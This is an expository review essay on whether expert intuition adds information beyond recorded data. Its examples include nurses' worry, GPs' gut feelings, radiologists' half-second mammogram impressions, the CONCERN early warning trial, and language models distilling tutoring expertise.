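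The averages for C also come mostly from novices. In the 27 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth classified as involving experts, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. The model's advantage over the judge was 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices. Experts were not more accurate than novices overall, though the experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable. The experts seem to have had knowledge that a linear formula left out, and it made up for nearly all the accuracy they lost by being inconsistent.

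C cannot show what that knowledge was. An expert might combine the listed cues non-linearly, so that the importance of one depends on another, or she might use a cue that the researchers did not list. The second explanation looks more likely. *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* reports that earlier studies had found little if any non-linearity in expert judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. A neural network could learn the non-linear combinations, but it could not use cues that were never recorded.

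### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare for a statistician to have estimated their effect. Adding a rule for them would not solve the problem, since countless other rare events could also keep the professor at home.

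People may find exceptions like the broken leg too often. Suppose the professor normally goes on nine Fridays out of ten. A forecaster who overrules the formula when he breaks his leg corrects one forecast. If she also overrules it on ten evenings when he has a slight cold or it is raining, and he still goes on nine of them, she gets one of those forecasts right instead of nine. Overruling the formula improves her forecasts only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer.

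A broken leg is also easy to put into words. If a nurse sees blood soaking through a dressing, she can tell the doctor why the patient's normal vital signs are misleading. Her worry about the pale patient is neither decisive nor easy to explain, so Meehl's exception does not cover it. A hospital could instead treat the worry as Dawes treated the doctors' scores for biopsies, by entering her rating from 0 to 4 in the formula with the pulse and blood pressure. It could then use past cases to work out how much weight the rating deserved, if any.

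### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he knew how the man would do in training and combat. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. Klein's work had started with fire commanders whose intuitions seemed to work. When the two decided to write a paper together, they expected to disagree on many issues but found they mostly agreed.

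Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition and draw two conditions from it. The first is that the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues. A building about to collapse probably gives some early sign, and so does a baby with a serious infection. A stock about to rise probably doesn't, because the price would already reflect any public information that could reveal the rise. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as stocks, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Regularity doesn't require certainty. A good poker player often loses a hand but can still learn which bets are favourable.

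The second condition is that the person has had enough opportunity to learn the regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. But feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A much milder version of this problem may arise when a nurse's worry leads a cautious doctor to transfer a patient to intensive care, because the transfer then seems to confirm the worry.

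Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under such conditions. The same professional may work under them for one task but not another. James Shanteau's 1992 review listed nurses both among the occupations where experts do well and among those where they do badly. Whether a nurse can recognise that a patient is deteriorating tonight is therefore a separate question from whether she can predict who will be back in hospital next year, since she may never learn if that prediction was right.

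Her confidence would not settle either question. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if that information is poor. Pallor and sweating, for example, are convincing together even though they overlap as evidence. An intuition based on long experience also feels much the same as one based on a misleading rule of thumb. Kahneman and Klein recommend checking their two conditions instead.

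Some of Karelaia and Hogarth's results complicate the condition about feedback. In the tasks they reviewed, people got better with practice, but telling them the outcome after each judgement did not measurably help. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did. Most of these were laboratory tasks with about a hundred practice trials, so years of practice on a ward may have a different effect. Still, a record of outcomes is probably not enough to make someone skilled.

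Kahneman and Klein also use their first condition to reinterpret the studies that followed Meehl's. Most of those studies involved noisy or very complex situations, so in their view the results show that people do worse than algorithms where cues are weak, not that people are generally inept. An algorithm can find weak regularities that a person would miss and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms also do better in highly predictable settings, such as running an airport train, where people err mainly because their attention occasionally lapses.

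The lens model supports only part of this. Inconsistency reduces a judge's accuracy more when the cues are more informative. Accordingly, Karelaia and Hogarth found that, for a given level of consistency, a model of the judge had a larger advantage over the judge in more predictable environments. But in field studies, unlike laboratory ones, judges were also more consistent when the environment was more predictable, which would offset some of that advantage.

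Kahneman and Klein describe their sharpest remaining differences as emotional rather than intellectual. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts shown up, while Klein enjoys hearing about failed bureaucratic procedures. When an organisation has trouble introducing an algorithm, Kahneman usually sees an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt formal methods. Klein's side stresses that an algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a world that will not soon change. Kahneman accepts these conditions. Both want people to keep supervising algorithms, although people tend to become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

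Klein emphasises that a real expert can recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a fresh look, while Kahneman is more concerned about professionals who are skilled at one task and don't notice that they have moved on to another. Neither had a figure for how often professionals' intuitions lack real skill, and they acknowledged that their hunches differed.

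## Whether experts perceive something the recorded data leave out

A formula that predicts deterioration better than a hospital's nurses may still lack information that some of them have. Suppose one nurse notices pallor, which nobody records, but weighs it poorly and rates patients differently when she is tired. Another looks only at the chart and is just as inconsistent. The formula could outperform both, even though the first nurse has noticed something it cannot use.

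Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show mathematically that an expert's predictions can contain information missing from the recorded data even when an algorithm is much more accurate. Comparing average accuracy therefore cannot establish whether the expert has such information, so they devised a test that looks for it directly.

### Swapping predictions between matched cases

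The test pairs cases that look alike in the data. If two patients have the same chart, any formula that uses only the chart must give them the same risk. A nurse who also relies only on the chart may still rate them differently, but only by chance, so her ratings would be about as accurate if someone swapped them. If swapping makes them less accurate, she probably knew something that was not in the chart. The test distinguishes such knowledge from skilful non-linear use of the recorded cues, which the C term of the lens model does not.

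In a hypothetical example, a nurse assessed ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair had matching charts. In four pairs, she made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome, so swapping her decisions within a pair would not change the number of errors. In each of the other six, only one patient deteriorated, and she called the doctor about that patient and not the other.

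A researcher now tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the nurse's two decisions if it lands heads, and counts the errors again. Each swap in the six pairs adds two errors, because the nurse is then credited with calling about the healthy patient and ignoring the sick one. The shuffled decisions can match hers only if all six coins land tails, which happens on average once in 64 attempts. The researcher repeats the shuffle perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce fewer errors than the nurse made, with a tie counting as half. Here it would be about 0.8%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If she had chosen correctly in only five of the six pairs, it would be about 6%, which is much weaker evidence.

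Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, assigns up to 23 points based on nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers recorded a bad outcome if a patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. Ideally, doctors would have admitted every patient who had a bad outcome and sent the others home.

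| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate than the doctors' decisions and caught nearly as many of the patients who needed to stay. Yet the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts. The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

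In the other 956 pairs the swap made no difference, probably in many cases because the doctors had admitted both patients. The test shows that the doctors had extra knowledge, but it doesn't measure how useful that knowledge was.

The extra information the doctors used was not necessarily tacit, either. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely and the score ignores them, but a doctor can ask the patient about them. An algorithm given the answer might do as well as the doctor. The result shows only that an algorithm could not learn everything the doctors used from those nine facts. Patients counted as identical may also have differed slightly, because the score sorts measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, but Alur and colleagues report similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways.

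A harder problem arises if the expert's decision affects the outcome. A patient has to be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there, so admission may itself make a "bad outcome" more likely. The study reduces this problem because a specialist usually decided on the procedure, and a patient whom doctors wrongly sent home would often have come back. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change what happens to students. A positive result there suggests that advisers may be using something outside the administrative data to decide how to help each student, but doesn't prove it.

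A negative result would not prove that experts know nothing beyond the recorded data, because there may be too few matching cases to detect what they know. When the data are full medical records or images, hardly any two cases match. For such data, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the data alone and another on the data plus the expert's prediction, then comparing how well they do on new cases.

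### Worry and gut feelings at the bedside

Romero-Brufau and colleagues found that ward nurses' worry scores predicted transfers to intensive care better than most published early warning scores, which hospitals calculate from vital signs and other records. They infer that at least some of the nurses' accuracy came from recognising patterns that are not in the vital signs. This is plausible but indirect, because the published scores come from studies of other patients. Ward nurses would be good subjects for a test that matches patients by their vital signs, but this study did not do so.

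In the same study, patients given the highest worry score had a 63% chance of a call to the rapid response team within a day. But nurses' worry is the most common reason for such calls, so this figure partly measures whether people acted on the worry.

Douw and colleagues report that nurses often describe feeling worried before vital signs change. But the reviewed studies were retrospective, and nurses who know that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried than they were.

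Some of what nurses notice is missing from the data only because nobody asks for it. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024) describes a scale on which nurses rate features such as a patient's gaze, skin colour and facial expression from 0 to 2. A hospital could record these ratings, or look for signs of worry in how nurses keep records, as the CONCERN trial did. Researchers could then match patients on the ratings too, and a positive result would mean that nurses had noticed something beyond the rated features.

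Family doctors see serious illness much less often. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 of them in Spain to record whether a patient with a new complaint had left them feeling alarmed or reassured. The doctors reported one feeling or the other in 97% of 1,487 consultations, and alarm in 22%. Of the patients the researchers could follow, 4.6% were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months. The doctors had reported alarm for 59% of these patients and 21% of the rest, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

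A serious diagnosis followed 12% of the alarms (the positive predictive value). When doctors felt reassured, 98% of patients had no serious diagnosis, only slightly more than the roughly 95% of all patients who had none.

When doctors felt alarmed, the odds of a serious diagnosis were still 5.3 times as high after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, symptoms associated with cancer and some features of the visit. The doctors were therefore probably not reacting only to those symptoms. But they may have relied on other facts in the record, and they also ordered more tests when alarmed, which may have led to earlier diagnoses.

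In *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when a doctor had reported a gut feeling. Experience seemed to help. In a Dutch study they reviewed, doctors with more than 15 years in practice were right in 43% of the cases they referred on a gut feeling, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors.

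Some of these feelings came from symptoms that any record would include, especially weight loss. Others came from cues more like the nurse's. One doctor described a patient's skin as "a magnolia colour", and others noticed a change in how someone they knew well sat or spoke. Some doctors left the gut feeling out of their referral letters because they thought it was "nothing big" or because specialists had rejected such referrals before, so the data lacked part of what they had noticed.

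A study of children in England found less evidence that clinicians perceive something the recorded data leave out. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. For 20% of the children, the doctor or nurse had a gut feeling that something was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, this feeling did not predict which children would return with worse symptoms or go into hospital.

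The study comes close to answering Alur's question because its records were unusually full. Clinicians had filled in a form covering dozens of symptoms and signs, including pallor and crackling sounds in the chest. Thirteen of those findings, together with the clinician's years of experience, predicted the gut feeling quite well (AUC 0.82). Clinicians could apparently record much of what triggered the feeling when a form included it.

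Even so, the feelings may have had some value of their own. Only 78 children went into hospital, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics and made referrals more often for children who worried them. If this helped, some accurate warnings would look like false alarms.

Evidence on serious infections in children is similarly mixed. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that doctors' alarm was of limited use in predicting bacterial infections, especially among doctors in training, but that feeling reassured did predict that a child had none. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, acting on gut feelings in one study could have caught two of six missed cases, but with 44 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on whether a false alarm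 means a second examination or a night in hospital.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Doctors at the bedside can look, listen and ask questions, so researchers struggle to tell what they based a judgment on. Experiments with mammograms avoid this problem by limiting radiologists to a single glimpse of an image. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016), radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after half a second, with a d′ of about 1. They did no better than chance when they tried to locate the abnormality.

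The radiologists also did better than chance when they saw only the opposite breast, which contained no visible cancer, so they were not relying on a difference between the two breasts. They did not seem to be simply judging how dense the tissue was. Evans and colleagues suggest that experts learn to recognise a statistical property spread across the whole image.

If so, the property might appear before a tumour does. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 breast radiologists and physicians 200 images for half a second each. Some were earlier mammograms of women who had cancer at a later screening, and 40 of these had no visible sign of it even in hindsight. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on these images, some only just.

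All 23 readers saw the same images, so a peculiarity of that set could have helped them all. In *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) tested 59 readers in four experiments, using different images, taken three years before a cancer became visible. They again found a small but statistically significant effect in the first three experiments, which included 41 American and British readers.

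| What readers saw for half a second | Study | Readers | Typical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast with a current cancer | Brennan and colleagues | 23 | 0.81 |
| Opposite breast | Brennan and colleagues | 23 | 0.64 |
| Earlier image with signs visible in hindsight | Brennan and colleagues | 23 | 0.65 |
| Earlier image with no visible sign | Brennan and colleagues | 23 | 0.56 |
| Both breasts, three years before a visible cancer | Evans and colleagues, 2019 | 41 | 0.54 |

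The last result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.21, which means that a reader who flagged 10% of the women who stayed healthy would flag only about 14% of those who later had cancer. A more flexible analysis of the ratings put the AUC at about 0.6, which is still low. In the fourth experiment, the researchers mixed in images with visible cancers, and the 18 readers as a group could no longer reliably pick out the early ones. The six most experienced readers still could, but six people are too few to rely on.

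The half-second limit may not matter much. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference in performance between radiologists who had half a second and those who had unlimited time. The radiologists did better than untrained people, so the ability probably depends on training or experience.

A radiologist can't safely act on her first impression. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, tested 39 readers on the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the typical reader's agreement with her own earlier ratings was 0.52, and agreement between different readers was 0.31.

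A reader's strong impression that an image was abnormal was quite informative. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 contained a current cancer and only two were normal. Low ratings were of very little use, because the 20 lowest-rated images included about five cancers and four normal images, which is close to what a random selection would contain. Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to keep searching when an image at first looks normal.

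When the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings, however, the two rounds agreed almost perfectly (0.96). The readers were evidently responding to some stable property of the images, but each reader picked it up unreliably. An algorithm that could measure this property might do so more consistently than any one radiologist.

### Adding the glimpse to an algorithm

An earlier study, *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021), tested whether radiologists' first impressions could improve a cancer detection program. Fifty-three radiologists each rated 80 cases, including 20 with cancer, after seeing each one for half a second. Their average rating had an AUC of 0.76, the deep learning program had 0.79, and a model that combined the two had 0.88. Alur and colleagues suggest much the same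 approach for data in which few cases match.

With only 80 cases, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. A clinic also can't ask 53 radiologists to glance at every mammogram. When the researchers added one radiologist's ratings at a time, the AUC rose by only about 3% on average, and ratings from 34 of the 53 improved it. In a separate experiment, 19 radiologists examined 60 cases both briefly and in the usual way. Combining each radiologist's two ratings also raised her AUC by about 3%.

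The emergency doctors could learn things from a patient that nobody had entered in the score, but the radiologists in the experiment saw only the image, which the program also had. Whatever the radiologists picked up was therefore in the recorded data, and a better algorithm could in principle find it. Gandomkar and colleagues point out that the program searched the image for local signs of cancer, so it may have missed a property of the image as a whole.

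Simple calculations can recover much of that property. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 readers who had done well in earlier tests. They then computed 130 features of each image, mostly measures of texture and variation in brightness. A model using these features distinguished the quarter of images with the highest average ratings from the quarter with the lowest with an AUC of 0.79, or 0.83 for earlier images with no visible sign of cancer. Leaving out the middle half made the task easier, and the model was predicting readers' impressions rather than cancer. Still, the results show that those impressions don't depend entirely on something only a person can see.

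Newer programs estimate a woman's future risk from the whole mammogram instead of searching it for a tumour. One such model, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, had an AUC of 0.90 for cancer within one year and 0.81 for cancer within five. Two standard statistical risk models scored 0.57 and 0.52. The new model did about as well as Mirai, an earlier program. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, Mirai scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on a similar measure in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

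These programs probably capture much of what radiologists sense in a glimpse, and more. Their scores are far above the 0.54 to 0.56 that readers achieved on images without visible signs, but the comparison is not fair, because the programs analysed different women and some of the cancers they predicted within a year may already have been visible. A program's design may also matter. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a risk model whose AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 when researchers added markers from a detection program, but warns that features designed to find tumours may miss part of the risk.

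Adding radiologists' half-second ratings to Mirai or a similar program, and checking whether its predictions improve, would settle the matter. If the predictions did not improve in a large enough sample, the program would already contain whatever useful information the ratings hold. No such study seems to have been published, so for now the 0.88 result is good evidence that one older detection program missed something, but weak evidence that today's risk models also miss something.

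### What algorithms find and radiologists do not

An algorithm may also find something in an image that experts cannot see even when they know where to look. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two cancer detection models on Norwegian mammograms from 2008 to 2018. Among the women who were eventually diagnosed, 61 had a risk score in the top 10% from at least one model both four years and two years before the cancer was found.

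The models also marked suspicious places on the images. On images taken four years before diagnosis, one model marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of its 43 high-scoring cases, and the other in 27 of its 47. Two experienced radiologists then examined the same images, knowing where the cancer would appear. In 89% of the correctly marked cases, they found either nothing at that spot or only vague signs that would probably not have justified calling the woman back. In about half, they found nothing.

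In the half-second experiments, radiologists sensed that something was wrong without knowing where. Here the models marked a location, but radiologists could not see why, even with unlimited time.

Martiniussen and colleagues selected the 61 women from 281 who had a cancer and two earlier screenings. Each model had scored only about one in six of the 281 highly at both screenings, so the result doesn't mean that the models can find most cancers four years early. Each model also gave a top-10% score to nearly 13,000 examinations, most of them of women with no cancer. The radiologists did not review those women's images, so nobody knows how often the models marked an equally convincing spot in a woman who stayed healthy.

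## Whether a system can learn from conduct what experts cannot put into words

The simplest way to find out what an expert notices is to ask her. Engineers did this in the 1980s to build expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules to problems such as diagnosing an illness. They interviewed experts at length and entered the experts' rules in the program. The interviews were so slow and unreliable that people in the field called them a bottleneck.

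The psychologist Robert Hoffman, who had studied experts in interpreting aerial photographs, described the problem in a well-known 1987 article. Experts left out things they did without thinking. The programs could use only rules, so engineers asked for rules, and experts supplied them whether or not they actually worked by rules. Even when an expert could name a sign, she often struggled to say how much it counted. A nurse might agree that pallor suggests deterioration but not know whether its weight should be 0.2 or 0.6.

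Drawing on his company's experience, D'Agapeyeff argued in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that getting knowledge from experts could be fairly simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A clerk who applies a company's refund policy can probably explain most of what she does. The nurse who can't say what is wrong is near the other extreme.

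Researchers can also study experts without relying on their explanations. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, a 1995 article by Hoffman and three co-authors, describes contrived tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking her about it. For example, a researcher might remove the temperature from a patient's chart and see whether a nurse's judgement changes. Such experiments take time, but hospitals already record much of what nurses do during a shift, and a model can search those records for patterns.

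### Finding worry in nurses' records

Nurses act differently when they are worried about a patient. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who measures vital signs every two hours when her unit requires it only every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60. That rate would not normally cause alarm, but this patient's is usually about 90.

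In a subtler case, a patient who is getting worse may still have a normal oxygen reading, but only because a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, explain that nurses typically add a comment beside the reading to alert doctors to this. Frequent comments of this kind were a strong sign that a patient would deteriorate.

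They used patterns of this kind to build a warning system called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Every hour, it uses the previous 24 hours of a patient's records to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Doctors and nurses see a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name when they log in. Nurses do not have to enter any extra data.

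The model depends mainly on how often and when nurses check patients and write things down, rather than the measurements themselves. It also makes some use of what they write. The version described in 2021 searched nurses' notes for 21 topics, including chest pain and "general concern".

The developers trained the model on patients' outcomes, so it did not have to assume every worried nurse was right. If extra checks at a certain hour were rarely followed by deterioration, the model could learn to ignore them. But as in the Mayo study, a worried nurse can help cause some of these outcomes, such as transfers to intensive care, so a trial that counts deaths is a better test.

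### The CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units either to show staff the icon or to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The table lists each patient under the first of these events to occur.

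| First event | With the icon (33,024 stays) | Without it (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (not significant) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means that the event was less likely with the icon at any given time. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Clinician calculates that this is about one death fewer for every 250 patients. Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2.

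This is impressive for a system that adds no new measurement, but the way the trial counted deaths makes the size of the benefit uncertain. The trial did not count a death if the patient had first had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer. More than 4,000 patients had one of those events first, and they were probably among the sickest in the trial. After adjustment, the results correspond to roughly 100 fewer deaths with the icon and 100 more transfers to intensive care. The benefit would disappear if all the extra transferred patients had later died, which is very unlikely, but some of them probably did.

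The extra transfers may also be how the system saved lives, since patients who reach intensive care early tend to do better. Liu, who summarised the trial for other doctors, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before introducing such a system.

Patients often moved between units with and without the icon, so the researchers dropped a planned comparison of whole units and analysed individual patients instead. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The trial took place during the pandemic, in two health systems, and nurses elsewhere may keep records differently.

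The trial did not compare CONCERN with a similar icon based on vital signs, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from tracking nurses' behaviour and how much from giving the whole team a simple, prominent warning. Scores based on vital signs may save lives too. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, combined 11 studies and found that the odds of death were about 21% lower where hospitals had adopted a widely used score of this kind. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced the score, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

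News reports about CONCERN often mention that it can warn of deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. That figure comes from the 2021 study of past records, in which a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high score on either of two common vital-sign systems six hours before. It compares average performance, so a doctor who sees a red icon cannot assume that she has two days to act.

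### How much the pattern of checks adds

Later work gives some idea of what nurses' behaviour contributes. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records from intensive care units to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. A model that used only how often staff had recorded each kind of observation had an AUC of 0.67, the same as a standard score based on vital signs. A model that used both had an AUC of 0.71.

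The combined model also raised fewer false alarms. About 26% of the patients it flagged went on to die or have a cardiac arrest, compared with 19% for the model that used only the frequency of observations and 12% for the standard score. The comparison somewhat favours the two models, because Wan and colleagues fitted them to the data but kept the standard score's points fixed. It still suggests that the frequency of observations carries information that the vital signs lack.

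Some of that information is probably not tacit. A nurse may check a patient more often because a doctor has told her to or the ward has a rule about patients with low blood pressure. CONCERN is designed to separate these reasons by detecting checks beyond what the hospital requires, but Wan's simpler model could not separate them.

The approach seems to work in many hospitals. In *Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) used a set of 208 American hospitals, training a model of this type on some and testing it on others. The model reached the expected level of performance in 94% of the new hospitals, although that level was low.

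### If nurses stop writing things down

CONCERN has learned to recognize how a nurse acts when she is worried, but not to detect what worries her. Rossetti and colleagues say that the nurse usually already knows the patient is at risk, and that the system makes her concern visible to everyone else. This could be very valuable on a ward where doctors wait for an abnormal vital sign before they act. Because the system relies on her concern, the hospital cannot use it to replace her. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that it would not work without nurses' decisions and the data they enter.

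Those data could become scarcer without anyone intending it. Respiratory rate, for example, is the one vital sign that hospital nurses still measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra entry shows that a nurse chose to count the patient's breaths. If the hospital gives every patient a sensor that records breathing each minute, doctors will have better measurements, but the number of entries will no longer reflect nurses' decisions.

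Rossetti and colleagues expect automatic monitoring to reduce the number of entries nurses make by hand. They think nurses will add more comments to the data in response, and they plan to adapt the model. That may work if nurses keep writing the comments themselves. But hospitals have begun to use AI scribes, which listen to conversations with patients and draft the notes. According to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, clinicians in early trials at two American health systems spent less time on notes but worried that the notes could become formulaic and leave out signs of emotion or uncertainty. If that happened, a warning system that searches notes for a nurse's concern would have less to find.

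Most nurses would welcome less paperwork. According to AMIA, an association for people who work on health information systems, Rossetti herself chairs 25x5, an initiative to reduce it. The two projects are compatible for now, because CONCERN uses records nurses already keep. A hospital that automates those records should retrain the model and check that its warnings are still accurate, since the icon could stay green because the record-keeping has changed rather than because the patient is well.

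The same thing could happen on an understaffed ward. A nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them but have no time for extra checks. She may also enter her observations in a batch at the end of the shift, so signs of her concern would reach the system hours late. Nurses and doctors who tried an early version of the system raised this habit as a problem.

The icon might change how nurses behave. A nurse who sees green may feel reassured and check less often, which would help keep the icon green. Another may discover that extra entries turn it yellow and bring a doctor sooner. The researchers foresaw that record-keeping might change and originally planned to release a new version of the model every three months. After an interim check at the first site, they decided this was unnecessary and used one version throughout. Rossetti therefore has some evidence that the model stayed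 accurate for about a year, but habits may take longer to change.

### Turning tutors' replies into advice

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* turned experts' conduct into written advice that a beginner could follow. Mina Cho and colleagues used records of maths lessons in which a young child makes a mistake. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says he has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, praised the attempt and awarded a point. An expert who read the exchange also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

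Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their method in three steps. A tutor should identify the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

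The researchers asked GPT-4o to reply to new mistakes using advice drawn either from the conversations or from the experts' own account. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they sounded. Replies based on the conversations scored 0.246 points higher on average.

In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes. The researchers compared their scores for usefulness and caring with those of experts who had replied to the same mistakes.

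| Advice the novices received | Novices | Average score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | −0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 87 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4o's advice, written without the conversations | 85 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o's advice from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4o's advice from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | +0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted advice scored 0.517 points higher than those with the experts' account. Most of the gain was in caring, where their replies scored about 0.8 points higher. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. Caring also improved most clearly in the first experiment.

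Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell, and that a language model can recover some of that knowledge. The first claim may well be true, but these results are weak evidence for it. The experts had mentioned encouragement, and the account based on their interviews lists it as one of ten strategies. GPT-4o made it the second of eight steps and told the tutor to begin the reply with it. About 60% of the replies from novices given those eight steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try". GPT-4o's three-step version, drawn from the same conversations, had no separate step for encouragement and did no better than the experts' account. Novices may simply have found a direct instruction easier to follow than a list of strategies.

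Another comparison is more favourable to the method. The researchers gave GPT-4o general tips from two university websites on correcting students. Its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the conversations, but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The advice from the conversations seems to have been about as useful as the experts' account and about as warm as ordinary teaching tips, which is a worthwhile combination even though both qualities could be put into words.

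The model also has to be good enough. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4o in the first experiment, the results were broadly similar. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the experts' account led to better replies than anything the model extracted. Today's models are considerably stronger than any of these and might find more in the same conversations.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

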